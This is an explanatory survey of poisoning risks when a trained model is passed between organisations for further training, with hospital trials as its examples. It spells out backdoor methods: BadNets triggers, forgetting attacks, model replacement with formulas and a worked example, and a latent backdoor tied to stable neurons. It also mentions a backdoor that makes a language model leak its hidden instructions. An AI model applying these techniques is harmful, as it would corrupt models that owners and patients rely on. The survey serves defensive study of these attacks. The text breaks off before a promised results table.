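# Sharing a model for further training: poisoning risks to the original owner in incremental learning

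## How trained models are shared for further training, and where the owner is exposed

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of the weights can train it further. Incremental learning, or continual learning, means training a model on new data or new tasks in sequence, without starting from scratch. One organisation can do this alone as its data come in, or organisations can pass the model between them. For example, a hospital with a network that finds tumours in brain scans might send the weights to a second hospital, which trains them further on its own patients' scans and sends them back.

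In that exchange, the first hospital is the model owner, the party that trains the original model, shares it, and decides whether to adopt what comes back. The second hospital is a contributor, and the weights it sends back are the returned model. Later users, such as clinics that install the finished model or developers who build on it, had no part in the training.

Organisations share models rather than data because weights are easier to move. *Multi-Institutional Deep Learning Modeling Without Sharing Patient Data* (Sheller, Reina and colleagues, 2018) lists the legal, privacy, technical and ownership obstacles to pooling medical scans. *A Survey of Incremental Transfer Learning* (Huang, Bert and colleagues, 2023) cites the EU's rules on data protection and medical devices. But the rules that keep a contributor's data on site also prevent the model's owner from inspecting it, so the owner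 has to judge the returned model without knowing what data it was trained on.

Even an honest contributor can damage a model, because training on new data changes the weights that the model's old abilities depend on, and the new data may contain nothing that preserves those abilities. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Quinn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a diagnostic model that needs regular updates but must still recognise the conditions it learned earlier.

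How much a network forgets depends on what is new. In class-incremental learning, the model must add new categories to a single list of possible answers, and *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) ranks this as the hardest setting for forgetting. Task-incremental learning is easier because, as *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) explains, the model is given each input's task at test time and doesn't have to distinguish between tasks. In domain-incremental learning, the data change but the question and possible answers stay the same, and there is usually less forgetting. Huang and colleagues place collaboration between hospitals close to this setting, since every centre makes the same diagnosis, often with different scanners and patients.

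One common remedy is to mix stored examples of the old data into the new training. A contributor cannot do that with data it has never seen, so Huang and colleagues study methods that work from the weights alone. In one family of them, the contributor minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_k \Omega_k\,(\theta_k^{\text{old}} - \theta_k)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the contributor's own data, $\theta^{\text{old}}$ is the set of weights the contributor received, and $\theta$ is the set of weights being trained. $\Omega_k$ estimates how important weight $k$ was for the earlier data, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty protects old knowledge. Training happens on the contributor's machines, so an owner who asks for the penalty cannot see whether the contributor applied it. If accuracy on the owner's cases then falls, ordinary forgetting is always a plausible explanation.

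### Five workflows

The simplest arrangement is institutional incremental learning (IIL), in which the model makes one pass along a line of contributors. The owner sends the weights to the first contributor, which trains them on its own data and forwards the result to the second, and so on until everyone receives the final version. Other work, including *A comparative study of federated learning methods for COVID-19 detection*, calls this single weight transfer. As Sheller and colleagues describe it, each contributor trains once and "may train the model however it chooses". In their own experiment, each contributor trained until its score on its own validation cases had not improved for eight epochs (passes through the training data), then forwarded the version that did best on this test, which only that contributor could run.

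In Huang and colleagues' formal description, centre $\mu$ receives the weights $\theta^{(\mu-1)}$ from the previous centre and looks for weights $\theta^{(\mu)}$ that minimise the error on its own dataset $C^{(\mu)}$, without access to any other centre's data. An owner who receives the model after the last centre therefore gets a single set of weights that combines everyone's training, and cannot tell one contributor's effect from another's unless somebody kept the intermediate versions.

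In InfoQ's practitioner's guide, *Developing Deep Learning Systems Using Institutional Incremental Learning*, the collaborator shares the trained model together with its metrics, and each organisation decides for itself whether to use it. The procedure includes no check for tampering. The guide also recommends institutional incremental learning (IIL) to reduce forgetting, on the grounds that each contributor starts from the previous one's weights. Sheller and colleagues count forgetting among the method's major disadvantages. Their view is better founded, because starting from the old weights does not stop training from overwriting them.

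Cyclic institutional incremental learning (CIIL), or cyclical weight transfer, sends the model through the same sequence of institutions repeatedly. *Investigation of distributed learning for automated lesion detection in head MR images* describes a typical procedure in which each institution trains the model for a set number of epochs (one, two or four in that study) and passes the weights to the next, in a fixed order, until a stopping rule applies. There is no central server. Sheller and colleagues fixed the number of epochs to limit forgetting, though both serial forms performed worse than averaging in their tests. The owner gets the model back once per cycle and can test it on its own cases each time. Testing on every institution's cases is harder because the institutions do not hold the same weights until training ends. To pick the best cycle, each institution would need an extra copy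 of the model in every round, and somebody would have to pool the scores.

In federated learning the contributors train in parallel. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) divides each round into three phases: a server sends the current model to a group of contributors, each contributor trains its copy on its own data and sends back an update, and the server combines the updates. With the usual weighted average, the new model is

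$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,u_i$$

where $w_t$ is the current model, $u_i$ the change that contributor $i$ proposes, $n_i$ the number of training examples it holds and $N$ the total. An owner that runs the server still sees no training data. It does see each contributor's proposal separately, before that proposal reaches the shared model, provided that the system does not encrypt the updates.

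An owner short of computing power or skill may instead outsource the training. It sends the weights and its own data to a contractor, which fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a particular purpose) and returns it. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) calls outsourcing the easiest setting for an attacker, because the contractor has the data and controls the whole training process. But unlike in the other workflows, the owner knows exactly which data the contractor should have used, and can in principle re-run part of the declared training to check whether it produces the claimed weights (replay verification).

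Finally, an owner can publish the weights for anyone to download. Strangers train them further and publish their own versions, one of which the owner or someone else then adopts. No one has to agree on the data or the method beforehand. Gao and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a popular model, retrains it on crafted data, and redistributes it through a model market.

Control over the weights, the data and the final decision falls differently in each case:

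| Workflow | Who holds the weights | Who sees the training data | Who can reject a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass (IIL) | Each contributor in turn, then everyone | Each contributor, its own only | The next recipient; the owner at the end |
| Repeated passes (CIIL) | Each contributor in turn, many times over | Each contributor, its own only | The next recipient; the owner at each return |
| Parallel training with averaging | The server and all selected contributors | Each contributor, its own only | The server, update by update |
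| Outsourced fine-tuning | The owner and the contractor | Both | The owner, on delivery |
| Public release and adoption | Anyone | Whoever trained that version | Each adopter, for itself |

### Poisoning, backdoors and forgetting attacks

A contributor can tamper with training in two ways, separately or together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls them data poisoning and model poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In data poisoning, an adversary inserts or modifies training samples so that normal training produces a harmful model. In model poisoning, the adversary controls the model and can alter its weights or the training procedure directly.

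A contributor training a network to read handwritten digits can paint a small white square in the corner of some of its training images and label all of those images "7", whatever digit they show. With ordinary training, the network still learns to read digits, but it also learns to classify images with the square as "7". This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Here the trigger is the white square. The example follows BadNets, a 2017 attack that NIST describes as the first backdoor poisoning attack.

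Gao and colleagues measure a backdoor by two numbers:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{clean test images that the model labels correctly}}{\text{all clean test images}}$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered test images that the model labels as the attacker wants}}{\text{all triggered test images}}$$

A successful attacker keeps the model's clean accuracy close to that of an untampered model and drives the attack success rate towards 100%. For the square on the digits, Gao and colleagues report that the model classified more than 99% of stamped images as the attacker's chosen number, with no loss of performance on ordinary images. The owner can compute clean accuracy from any set of labelled digits, but can't compute the attack success rate without knowing about the square.

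All of this is data poisoning, because the contributor changed only images and labels. The contributor could also plant the same behaviour by model poisoning, for instance by rewriting the loss function (the error formula that training minimises) or adjusting selected weights after training.

A forgetting attack aims to destroy what the model learned earlier. Suppose the network already reads the digits 0 to 7 and the contributor is supposed to teach it 8 and 9. The contributor can corrupt the images of 8 and 9 so that training on them makes the network forget more about the other digits than it otherwise would. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, test such attacks with standard image corruptions such as Gaussian blur, and note that earlier attacks on continual learning also aimed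 to increase forgetting. Unlike a backdoor, a forgetting attack lowers clean accuracy, so an owner who still has test images of the old digits can measure the damage, but can't tell from the score whether anyone caused it on purpose.

### What the owner gives away

An owner who shares a model for further training gives the contributor the access that the stronger poisoning attacks need. Several researchers doubt that attackers have this access in practice. NIST remarks that poisoning attacks are hard to mount in the real world because they require control over the training process. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) calls the access behind model poisoning potentially unrealistic outside federated learning. Pawlak and colleagues object to attacks that rely on access to the trained model, as four of the six earlier attacks in their comparison do. These objections are fair when the attacker is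 an outsider trying to reach into a company's training pipeline, but they don't apply when the owner has granted the access. They also don't establish how often contributors are hostile.

The model file gives the contributor full knowledge of the weights. The contributor can make unlimited copies, try an attack on them in private, and run published detection methods on the result before sending anything back. Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls training can also design the loss function so that the network learns to evade known defences while it learns the backdoor. The contributor normally knows the model and its parameters but not the owner's original training data, which makes it a "gray-box" attacker in NIST's terms.

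The owner knows much less about the contributor's side. It may receive a description of the data and some scores, but both come from the contributor. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) models a closely related situation in which the adversary knows the current state of the model and the current dataset, and neither the adversary nor the defender can return to the data of earlier tasks. An owner who shares a model is slightly better off, since it can keep its original data and withhold part of it as a test set that no contributor has seen.

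How far one contributor can move the model depends on the workflow. In the brain-scan data used by Sheller and colleagues, ten institutions had training sets of 3 to 70 patients, with 165 patients in all. Under weighted averaging, the smallest institution's update gets about 2% of the weight in each round. If the same institution trains last in an IIL sequence, the file it returns becomes the entire model. An honest institution changes the model's weights only through its training, but nothing in the workflow limits a dishonest one to those changes. Kelly and colleagues therefore consider averaging conceptually more robust when a network of sites contains a limited number of adversaries, although they also warn that a single compromised site affects the integrity of the model. Even under averaging, a hostile contributor can overcome its 2% share by enlarging its update until it outweighs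 the others, an attack known as model replacement.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (2023) argues that when data arrive as a stream, an adversary who poisons them at any one time can affect earlier or later tasks, including tasks the adversary knows nothing about. A contributor's position in the chain therefore also matters because an early contributor can shape what later ones build on.

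### Harm to the owner and harm passed on

If the model is poisoned, the owner may adopt a version that performs worse than the one it sent out, or that has lost the ability it was built for, and it has to do the work of finding out. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) notes that participants may also lose confidence and withdraw once an attack disrupts the shared model. An owner who notices in time can recover the model if it has kept the version it sent. Pawlak and colleagues use this as a defence. They save the weights before each new task, test for poisoning afterwards, and go back to the saved version if the test is positive.

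A backdoor is more likely to harm people other than the owner. Once the owner adopts the returned model and distributes it, every copy carries the hidden behaviour under the owner's name, and going back to an old version does not fix copies already in use. Gao and colleagues give the examples of a skin cancer screening system that misdiagnoses lesions when the trigger is present, and a face recognition system that identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of black-framed glasses as an authorised person.

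Two things limit this kind of harm. First, the trigger has to reach the model's input. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the test data. Outsiders have fewer chances to present a trigger to a network that reads only scans from the hospital's own machines than to one that reads images from a camera at a door. Second, the later user may retrain the model for a new purpose with new answer categories, which can weaken the attack. Gao and colleagues discuss one early attack in which, after such retraining, the trigger could still reduce accuracy but could no longer steer the model to a chosen answer, because the attacker did not know the new categories. They nevertheless treat reusing a tampered model as a security risk, because later users commonly keep the part of the network that extracts features from the input,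 and an attacker can place the backdoor there.

### What an owner assumes on accepting a returned model

An owner who adopts a returned model relies on at least some of these assumptions:

- Contributors are honest.
- Enough of the contributors are honest, even if some are not.
- Later honest training removes any tampering.
- Harm would show in the owner's tests.
- The contributor carried out the agreed training.
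- The file received is the file sent.

Medical projects sometimes assume that participants are honest. *Encrypted federated learning for secure decentralized collaboration in cancer image analysis* assumes that all parties trust one another, but acknowledges that with more participants, some might send adversarial updates. The system's encryption keeps the weights confidential but does not verify that they are benign.

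Averaging can tolerate a dishonest minority if the server combines updates in a way that limits that minority's influence. A serial workflow does not combine updates, so the owner has to trust every contributor or hope that later contributors' training will remove the tampering. That hope has some support from NIST, which reports that most backdoors planted by malicious contributors in federated models fade if those contributors do not take part regularly. An attacker can make a backdoor last longer by placing it in weights that the model otherwise hardly uses. In IIL, nobody trains the model after the last contributor, so anything that contributor plants stays intact.

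The most familiar safeguard is to test the updated model before accepting it. *Secure healthcare data management using federated learning, blockchain, and explainable artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, recommends a formal checkpoint at each update, where the model must score above a set threshold on held-out clinical benchmarks. This would stop a crude attack that makes the model forget abilities the benchmarks cover, but it would miss a backdoor, which doesn't lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

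The owner can check whether a contributor carried out the agreed training only if the parties agreed on a procedure. Under the loose form of IIL, there is no such procedure, because each institution trains as it likes.

The assumption about the file itself is the easiest to secure. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns of model swap attacks, in which an adversary replaces the legitimate weights with those of a separately trained, poisoned model. It recommends checksums (short codes computed from a file, which change if the file changes) and signed checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). These let the owner confirm that the file is the one the contributor signed, but they do not protect against a contributor who poisons the model before signing it.

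## Hospital trials of passing a model from site to site

Research on passing a model between hospitals began as a way around the obstacles to pooling patient data. The researchers wanted to know how much accuracy a group of hospitals would lose by moving the model instead of the scans, and did not study tampering. Their results still show how a returned model behaves when every contributor is honest, which is the baseline an owner needs to recognise a dishonest one. Most of these trials simulated the exchanges by dividing existing hospital data into "institutions" and moving the model between them on the research team's own computers.

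### Accuracy under serial training

Chang, Balachandar and colleagues (2017), in *Institutionally Distributed Deep Learning Networks*, trained a network to distinguish healthy eyes from eyes with diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. They simulated four institutions by randomly drawing 1,500 patients for each from a public collection of retinal photographs. Networks trained on only one institution's data classified 56.3% of the test images correctly on average, little better than guessing. Passing a network through all four institutions once gave 68.1% accuracy. Repeated passes gave between 75.9% and 77.8%, depending on how many epochs each institution trained the network before passing it on. Training on the pooled data gave 78.7%.

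They then divided 6,000 patients among 20 institutions, with 300 patients each. A model trained on one institution's data was 49.8% accurate, no better than chance. Accuracy rose as more institutions joined the cycle, reaching 78.7% with all 20, the same as with pooled data. An owner as small as one of these institutions has the most to gain from sharing its model, but if the returned model is bad, it can't fall back on the version it sent out, because that version was useless.

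The conditions favoured the method. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that all the institutions had the same number of patients and the same proportion of disease, and that they differed little because their data came from one dataset. To detect when training had stopped improving, they also used a shared validation set of 3,000 patients, which hospitals that cannot share data would not have.

In their 2018 study, Sheller and colleagues tested the workflow on less convenient data. They used the public BraTS collection of brain scans and grouped the patients by the institution that had contributed them. The network had to mark the pixels that belong to a tumour, and the Dice score measured how well its marking overlapped with an expert's:

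$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap T|}{|P| + |T|}$$

Here $P$ is the set of pixels the model marks and $T$ is the set the expert marks. If each contains 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 160/200, or 0.8. Identical markings score 1 and markings with no overlap score 0. Different human experts' markings of the same whole tumour score about 0.85 against one another.

With pooled data, the network scored 0.862. The table shows the scores for the methods that keep data on site, first with the ten real institutions and then with simulated groups, to which the researchers assigned patients evenly and at random.

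| Method | 10 real institutions | 4 simulated | 8 simulated | 16 simulated | 32 simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.857 |
| Repeated passes (CIIL) | 0.82 | 0.843 | 0.839 | 0.82 | 0.809 |
| One pass (IIL) | 0.803 | 0.841 | 0.823 | 0.82 | 0.701 |

When the data was split across 32 institutions, with fewer than six patients each on average, the score for institutional incremental learning (IIL) fell to 0.701. Scarce data cannot fully explain the drop, because averaging scored 0.857 on the same split.

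*Federated learning in medicine* (Sheller, Edwards and colleagues, 2020), a larger follow-up, used data from 210 patients at ten institutions and added test scans from two hospitals outside the group. IIL scored 0.825 on the group's validation cases, against 0.857 for averaging. On scans from one of the outside hospitals, the MD Anderson Cancer Center, IIL scored 0.781 and averaging scored 0.82. CIIL came close to averaging, with 0.853 on the group's cases, but only after the researchers added a step for choosing among the versions produced by the cycles.

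### Forgetting as cover for sabotage

A model's performance can change as it moves from one institution to the next, and an average score does not show this. In the 2018 study, the CIIL scores had a standard deviation of 0.04 across cycles and runs. Sheller and colleagues also found that the model's score on the first institution's training scans peaked immediately after that institution had trained it, then fell as the others trained it. In their 2020 study, the drops recurred as the model returned to the same institutions. Accuracy in the retinal experiments had not fallen like this from cycle to cycle, which Sheller and colleagues attribute to the data in those experiments, possibly to how similar the simulated institutions were.

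Huang and colleagues measured this instability by testing the model on each centre's images after every transfer. They call the share of cases in which accuracy held steady or rose "monotonicity". In their main trial, five centres held random shares of a set of everyday photographs and passed the model around repeatedly with ordinary training. Monotonicity was 63%. In the other 37% of cases, a centre's accuracy fell after a transfer, although nobody had attacked the model and the centres' data were alike. Some of these falls must have been trivial, because each centre tested on only 100 images and a single extra error counted as a fall.

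Accuracy dropped more when the centres differed. The researchers added random noise to the fifth centre's images to simulate a hospital with poorer scans. Final average accuracy fell from 56.2% to 50.2%, while a model trained on the pooled data, including the noisy images, lost less than two points. Accuracy at the other four centres typically dropped just after the noisy centre had trained the model.

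These experiments measured only forgetting caused by honest contributors, but the results imply that an owner would have trouble telling it from sabotage. If a contributor deliberately makes the model forget, the owner sees accuracy on its own cases drop after that contributor's turn. An honest hospital with unusual patients or a poor scanner causes the same drop. Waiting to see whether the drop recurs doesn't help much, because honest institutions also cause drops on every turn.

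An attacker has less of this cover when the workflow reduces forgetting. Huang and colleagues tried one method that trains the model to keep its earlier predictions on the new centre's images, and another that merges the weights from the different centres. With the noisy centre last, both came within about one point of pooled training. Federated averaging was also much steadier than CIIL in the 2018 brain-scan trial, with a standard deviation of 0.002. That comparison is somewhat unfair to CIIL, because its figure includes the variation across every cycle, while the federated figure only compares whole runs. Even so, an owner could notice much smaller sabotage if the model's results normally varied less than they do under CIIL.

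### Passing on stored representations

The most elaborate attempt to limit forgetting between hospitals concerned sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure in response to infection. In *Leveraging clinical data across healthcare institutions for continual learning*, Amrollahi, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict the onset of sepsis four hours ahead. They trained it on the records of more than 104,000 intensive-care patients from four American hospital systems, one system at a time.

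The first hospital trains the whole network, then freezes the first layer for all later training. It runs the records of a random sample of its patients through the frozen layer and stores the outputs, called hidden representations. These are lists of numbers that the deeper layers can learn from in place of the original records. The second hospital receives the weights and the stored representations, and trains the deeper layers on a mixture of those representations and ones from its own patients. It then adds a sample of its own representations to the stored set and sends the set and the updated weights to the third hospital.

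The training also penalises changes to weights that mattered at earlier hospitals, much like the penalty method described above. The importance $I_n$ of weight $\theta_n$ is a running average that each training epoch updates by

$$I_n \leftarrow \beta\, I_n + (1-\beta)\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_n}\right)^2$$

where $L$ is the training error and $\beta$ was 0.8. A weight whose small changes have a large effect on the error gets a high importance, and moving it later costs more.

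Amrollahi and colleagues trained a model at four hospitals in turn. After the initial training, 37.3% of its alarms at the first hospital were correct. After training at all four hospitals with their new method, 39.3% were correct. When each hospital simply fine-tuned the weights it received, the figure fell to 31.3%, so ordinary forgetting alone lowered it by six percentage points.

The study does not consider an attacker, but the frozen layer gives the owner a partial check for tampering. The owner can compare that layer number by number with the one it sent out, and any difference shows that somebody departed from the agreed training. The same comparison does not work for the deeper layers, since they are supposed to change.

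Later hospitals train on the stored representations, so a contributor that adds false ones, or attaches wrong diagnoses to real ones, can keep influencing the model after its own turn has ended. The hospitals that receive them see lists of numbers and cannot look up the patients. The contributor also receives a coded sample of the owner's patients, which it can use to check that a tampered model still performs well on similar cases. Amrollahi and colleagues call data and label quality a key requirement and suggest screening for outliers, but they are concerned with noisy records rather than deliberate tampering. A contributor that knows the screening method could make its additions look typical.

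### Who trains last and who picks the final version

In the 2020 study, Sheller and colleagues found that the final model in an IIL sequence is heavily biased towards the last institution to train it, and they write that "no mitigation exists for bias introduced by the last institution". They ran their sequences from the smallest institution to the largest because that order had done better in early tests. In the full group, the last institution to train had 88 of the 210 patients.

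The bias discussed in these hospital trials was unintentional and came from one hospital's scanners and patients. The same mechanism lets a dishonest last contributor make the final changes to the weights. The owner could train the model last, which would shift it back towards its own cases but might not remove a backdoor.

With repeated passes, someone also has to choose which version of the model to keep, although normally no version is tested at every site. Sheller and colleagues tried two selection rules, both of which start with each institution saving the version that scored best on its own validation cases. Under "random local", the group picks one of the saved versions at random. Under "best local", the institutions share all the saved versions, test each one on every institution's cases and keep the one that scores best overall. The average score was 0.824 with "random local" and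 0.853 with "best local".

The choice of rule also affects security, although the study assesses the two rules only for accuracy. Under the random rule, one dishonest institution among ten has a one-in-ten chance of getting the group to adopt whatever model it nominates. The full comparison would reject a visibly damaged model, but not a backdoored one that does well on ordinary scans. It also relies on scores that the institutions report themselves.

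In some designs, a coordinator judges the results. Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *A Peer-to-peer Federated Continual Learning Network for Improving CT Imaging*, trained a model to clean up low-dose CT scans by passing it around four datasets. Each institution measured the image quality its newly trained version achieved on 100 reserved cases. After every cycle, a controller used these measurements to change the order of the institutions or the amount of training each one did. This is a sensible way to manage quality, but the controller has no independent way to check the measurements each institution reports about its own version.

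### Honesty as a stated assumption

*Encrypted federated learning for secure decentralized collaboration in cancer image analysis* gives the clearest statement of trust. Its threat model, the description of whom a system must defend against, starts from a "mutually trusting confederation of data owners". The only party under suspicion is the server that combines their updates, which the researchers expect to do its job properly while extracting whatever it can about patients.

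The researchers had good reason to worry about the server, because they could reconstruct the brain scans used for training from unencrypted updates after only 120 iterations of an attack. Once they encrypted the updates, 40,000 iterations produced nothing recognisable. They note that a project can, if necessary, add existing defences against malicious participants, such as a hospital that poisons the model. Encryption makes these defences harder to use, since a server that cannot read an institution's update cannot inspect it for tampering in the usual way.

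Sheller and colleagues come closer to the owner's problem in the 2020 study, where they warn that training involves several parties, "each of which can tamper with some portion of the training". Their example again concerns privacy. A malicious participant could make the model memorise more of the other hospitals' data than the task requires, and then extract it. They recommend tamper-resistant hardware and proper identity checks. A participant with that much control over training could also plant a backdoor.

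These studies asked whether the models could learn at all, so it was reasonable to assume that contributors were honest, but the assumption limits what a later project can conclude from their success. The brain-scan trials are good evidence that averaging beats serial training on that task, and they give a future owner some idea of how much scores vary when contributors are honest. They don't show how often real contributors cheat or how much damage a cheating contributor could do, because the researchers acted as every contributor.

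### Checkpoints and update logs

Hostile updates get more attention in recent proposals. The 2026 review *Secure healthcare data management using federated learning, blockchain, and explainable artificial intelligence* lists three main risks for models that hospitals keep updating: deliberate injection of corrupted data, gradual drift in the patient population, and small errors that build up over many updates. It recommends testing against clinical benchmarks before each update.

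Besides the benchmark test, the review proposes software that rejects statistically unusual updates before they enter the model. It also proposes recording every update on a blockchain, a shared ledger in which each entry depends on the one before, so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. Investigators could then check the record when a model malfunctions. The review doesn't test these measures, and it lists real-time detection of attacks on federated training as an unsolved problem.

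The pass mark for a benchmark test would be hard to set for a model that travels from site to site. CIIL in the 2018 brain-scan trial averaged 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.04. If those scores followed a normal distribution, a pass mark of 0.80 would reject about three in ten versions from honest cycles. A pass mark of 0.74 would reject only about one in forty, but it would also let a saboteur lower an average model's score by up to 0.08 without failing the test. More test cases would not solve this, because much of the variation comes from the training itself.

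The log would also help the owner tell which contributor did what, which is difficult in serial training. If each institution records the version it received and the version it passed on, the owner can later test the model before and after every turn and find where a problem began. Somebody has to keep the weights themselves for these tests, because a ledger of checksums can only be used to confirm which file an institution sent.

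## Attack experiments in which the contributor controls the returned weights

How much a contributor's tampering affects the finished model depends on whether the owner averages the returned weights with others, uses them unchanged, or trains them further.

### Averaging and replacement

Under averaging, a contributor that merely trains its copy on backdoored images achieves little. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found that the other updates cancelled out most of its contribution and the shared model soon forgot the rest. They therefore designed model replacement. The attacker prepares the complete model $X$ that it wants the group to adopt, then enlarges the difference between $X$ and the current model so that it survives the averaging. It submits

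$$\tilde{w} = \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - w_t) + w_t$$

where $w_t$ is the current model, $n$ the number of participants and $\eta$ a setting that controls how far the server moves the model in each round. The formula assumes that the honest participants' changes roughly cancel one another, which becomes more accurate as training nears its end.

Take a single weight that currently stands at 0.50. Ten parties train the model, the server takes a plain average (so $n/\eta = 10$), and the nine honest parties return 0.50. The attacker wants the new value to be 0.80, so it must return a value $v$ for which

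$$\frac{9 \times 0.50 + v}{10} = 0.80$$

This gives $v = 3.50$, and so does the replacement formula, $10 \times (0.80 - 0.50) + 0.50$. The 3.50 would stand out on a server where all ten values are visible. In a serial workflow the attacker returns 0.80, because its file becomes the model, and 0.80 may be an ordinary value for that weight.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested replacement on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. They simulated 100 participants, ten of whom trained the model in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars with an unusual feature, such as green paint or racing stripes, as birds. One attacker taking part in one round raised the attack success rate to almost 100% immediately, without reducing accuracy on the main task. Poisoned data alone failed in the same test. Over 100 rounds, an attacker who controlled 1% of the participants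 and used replacement did as well as one who controlled 20% and used poisoned data.

Encryption can prevent the server from inspecting individual updates, so a conspicuous one may go unnoticed. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that even when the server can inspect them, the attacker can train the model with a penalty for looking unusual, based on the server's own measure of abnormality.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as less realistic in practical federated systems than gradual poisoning by ordinary participants. This objection does not apply to institutional incremental learning (IIL), where each contributor is supposed to replace the whole model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues noted that even plain training on backdoored data succeeds immediately in systems that apply a participant's update directly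 to the shared model.

Averaging does not reliably protect networks without a central server either. In peer-to-peer federated learning, each participant combines its neighbours' updates with its own model. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, simulated 60 participants learning to read handwritten digits, with three attackers in well-connected positions. The models reached 97% accuracy on clean data, and the attack succeeded 99% of the time. Limiting the size of neighbours' updates much more tightly than that of each participant's own cut attack success to zero and left accuracy at 96%. An owner who adopts a returned file outright has no comparable limit, but could create one by merging the returned weights with its own.

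### How far later training weakens a backdoor

A serial attacker has more trouble after its turn, because further training by later contributors or the owner may weaken the backdoor.

In the photograph experiments, the backdoor gradually weakened after the single attack, but it lasted longer when the trigger was cars in front of a striped wall than when it was green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspected that the honest participants' images were closer to the green cars, so training on them overwrote that backdoor sooner. In a second experiment, with about 83,000 simulated participants, the attacker wanted a text-prediction model to complete a particular sentence with a chosen word. Even a fairly poor backdoor of this kind remained effective for more than 20 rounds. With repeated passes (CIIL), a backdoor would not need to last as long, since the attacker gets another turn in every cycle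 and can restore it after the others' training weakens it.

The decline was uneven on the photographs, where attack success dropped soon after the attack and then rose again. This happened because honest updates moved the model away from the attacker's version and later back towards one that contained the backdoor. Even an owner who knew the trigger could wrongly conclude that the backdoor had gone if they tested it during the drop.

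A backdoor that partly survives further training is also hard to notice. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a language model reveal its hidden instructions when the input reaches a certain length. Fine-tuning the model to sort news articles by subject, a task unrelated to the backdoor, reduced the attack success rate to about 40%. The model sorted the articles with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for a clean model fine-tuned on the same task, so an owner checking only this accuracy would have seen nothing wrong.

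### Tying a backdoor to stable neurons

The attacks described so far leave it largely to chance whether a backdoor survives later training. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) tried to make a backdoor last without further action by the attacker.

The researchers first confirmed that older attacks fade. They divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two categories each and trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, on them in turn. During the first task they planted one of three backdoors: BadNets, a version whose trigger varies from image to image, or one that leaves all the training labels correct. They then used heatmaps to show which part of a picture of a dog most influenced the network's answer. The trigger had the most influence at first, but the dog's face became more influential as the network learned new tasks. All three attacks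 failed after two or three new tasks.

Those heatmaps follow one example, and the wider results are less reassuring. Under one learning method, the three older attacks had average success rates of 73% to 75% over the five tasks. Even with a 100% success rate after the first task, they would have averaged about two-thirds over the next four, so an owner could not have counted on two or three further tasks to make the model safe.

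Guo and colleagues then looked for parts of the network that later training barely changes. A neuron uses its weights to combine its inputs into a single number. They chose 200 neurons that were important for the first task and 200 at random, and measured how far their weights moved as the network learned the other four tasks. The mean variation was 0.05 for the important neurons and 0.36 for the random ones. An appendix gives averages of 0.30 and 0.90 for a similar comparison, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the important neurons changed less in both.

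Their explanation is that each task relied mostly on its own neurons. The largest overlap between any two tasks was 6.4%, so later training was unlikely to disturb the neurons an earlier task used.

A contributor who controls only one task can use this to make a backdoor last. The contributor cannot observe future training but can estimate which neurons matter for its own task, and these are largely the same as the stable ones. The estimate measures how sensitive the training error is to each neuron, much like the importance scores in the anti-forgetting methods described earlier, but the contributor uses it to choose which weights will hold the backdoor.

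In what Guo and colleagues call the latent task backdoor, the attacker changes the training error for its own task to

$$\ell = L\big(f_\theta(x^+),\, y^+\big) + \max\big\{0,\; L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) - \varepsilon\big\}$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ measures the error of its answers. $x^+$ is an image with the trigger and $y^+$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants, while $x$ is an ordinary image and $y$ its correct answer. Minimising the first term trains the network to answer $y^+$ when the trigger is present. The second term is zero while the error on ordinary images stays below the tolerance $\varepsilon$, so the attacker preserves clean accuracy only to within that tolerance. During this training, the attacker also adjusts the weights of the important neurons so that these neurons respond to the trigger.

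All later tasks use honest data and honest code. The attacker therefore has the same opportunity as a single dishonest contributor in IIL.

Guo and colleagues also tested a "blind" attack. The attacker tampers with the training code to change the error calculation in every task, but never sees the data or directly controls the training. This attack performed about as well as the latent attack, and it matters to an owner who continues training with code supplied by a contributor.

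#### Results across six learning methods

The researchers tested the latent attack with six methods for limiting forgetting. Synaptic Intelligence (SI) and Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalise changes to important weights. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the model to keep its earlier predictions, and Context-Dependent Gating (XdG) activates different neurons for different tasks. A-GEM mixes stored examples of old material into the new training, and Deep Generative Replay (DGR) mixes in artificial ones.

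They planted the backdoor in the first task by adding a small black square to 5% of its images. The table shows the results for ResNet18 on the five CIFAR-10 tasks.

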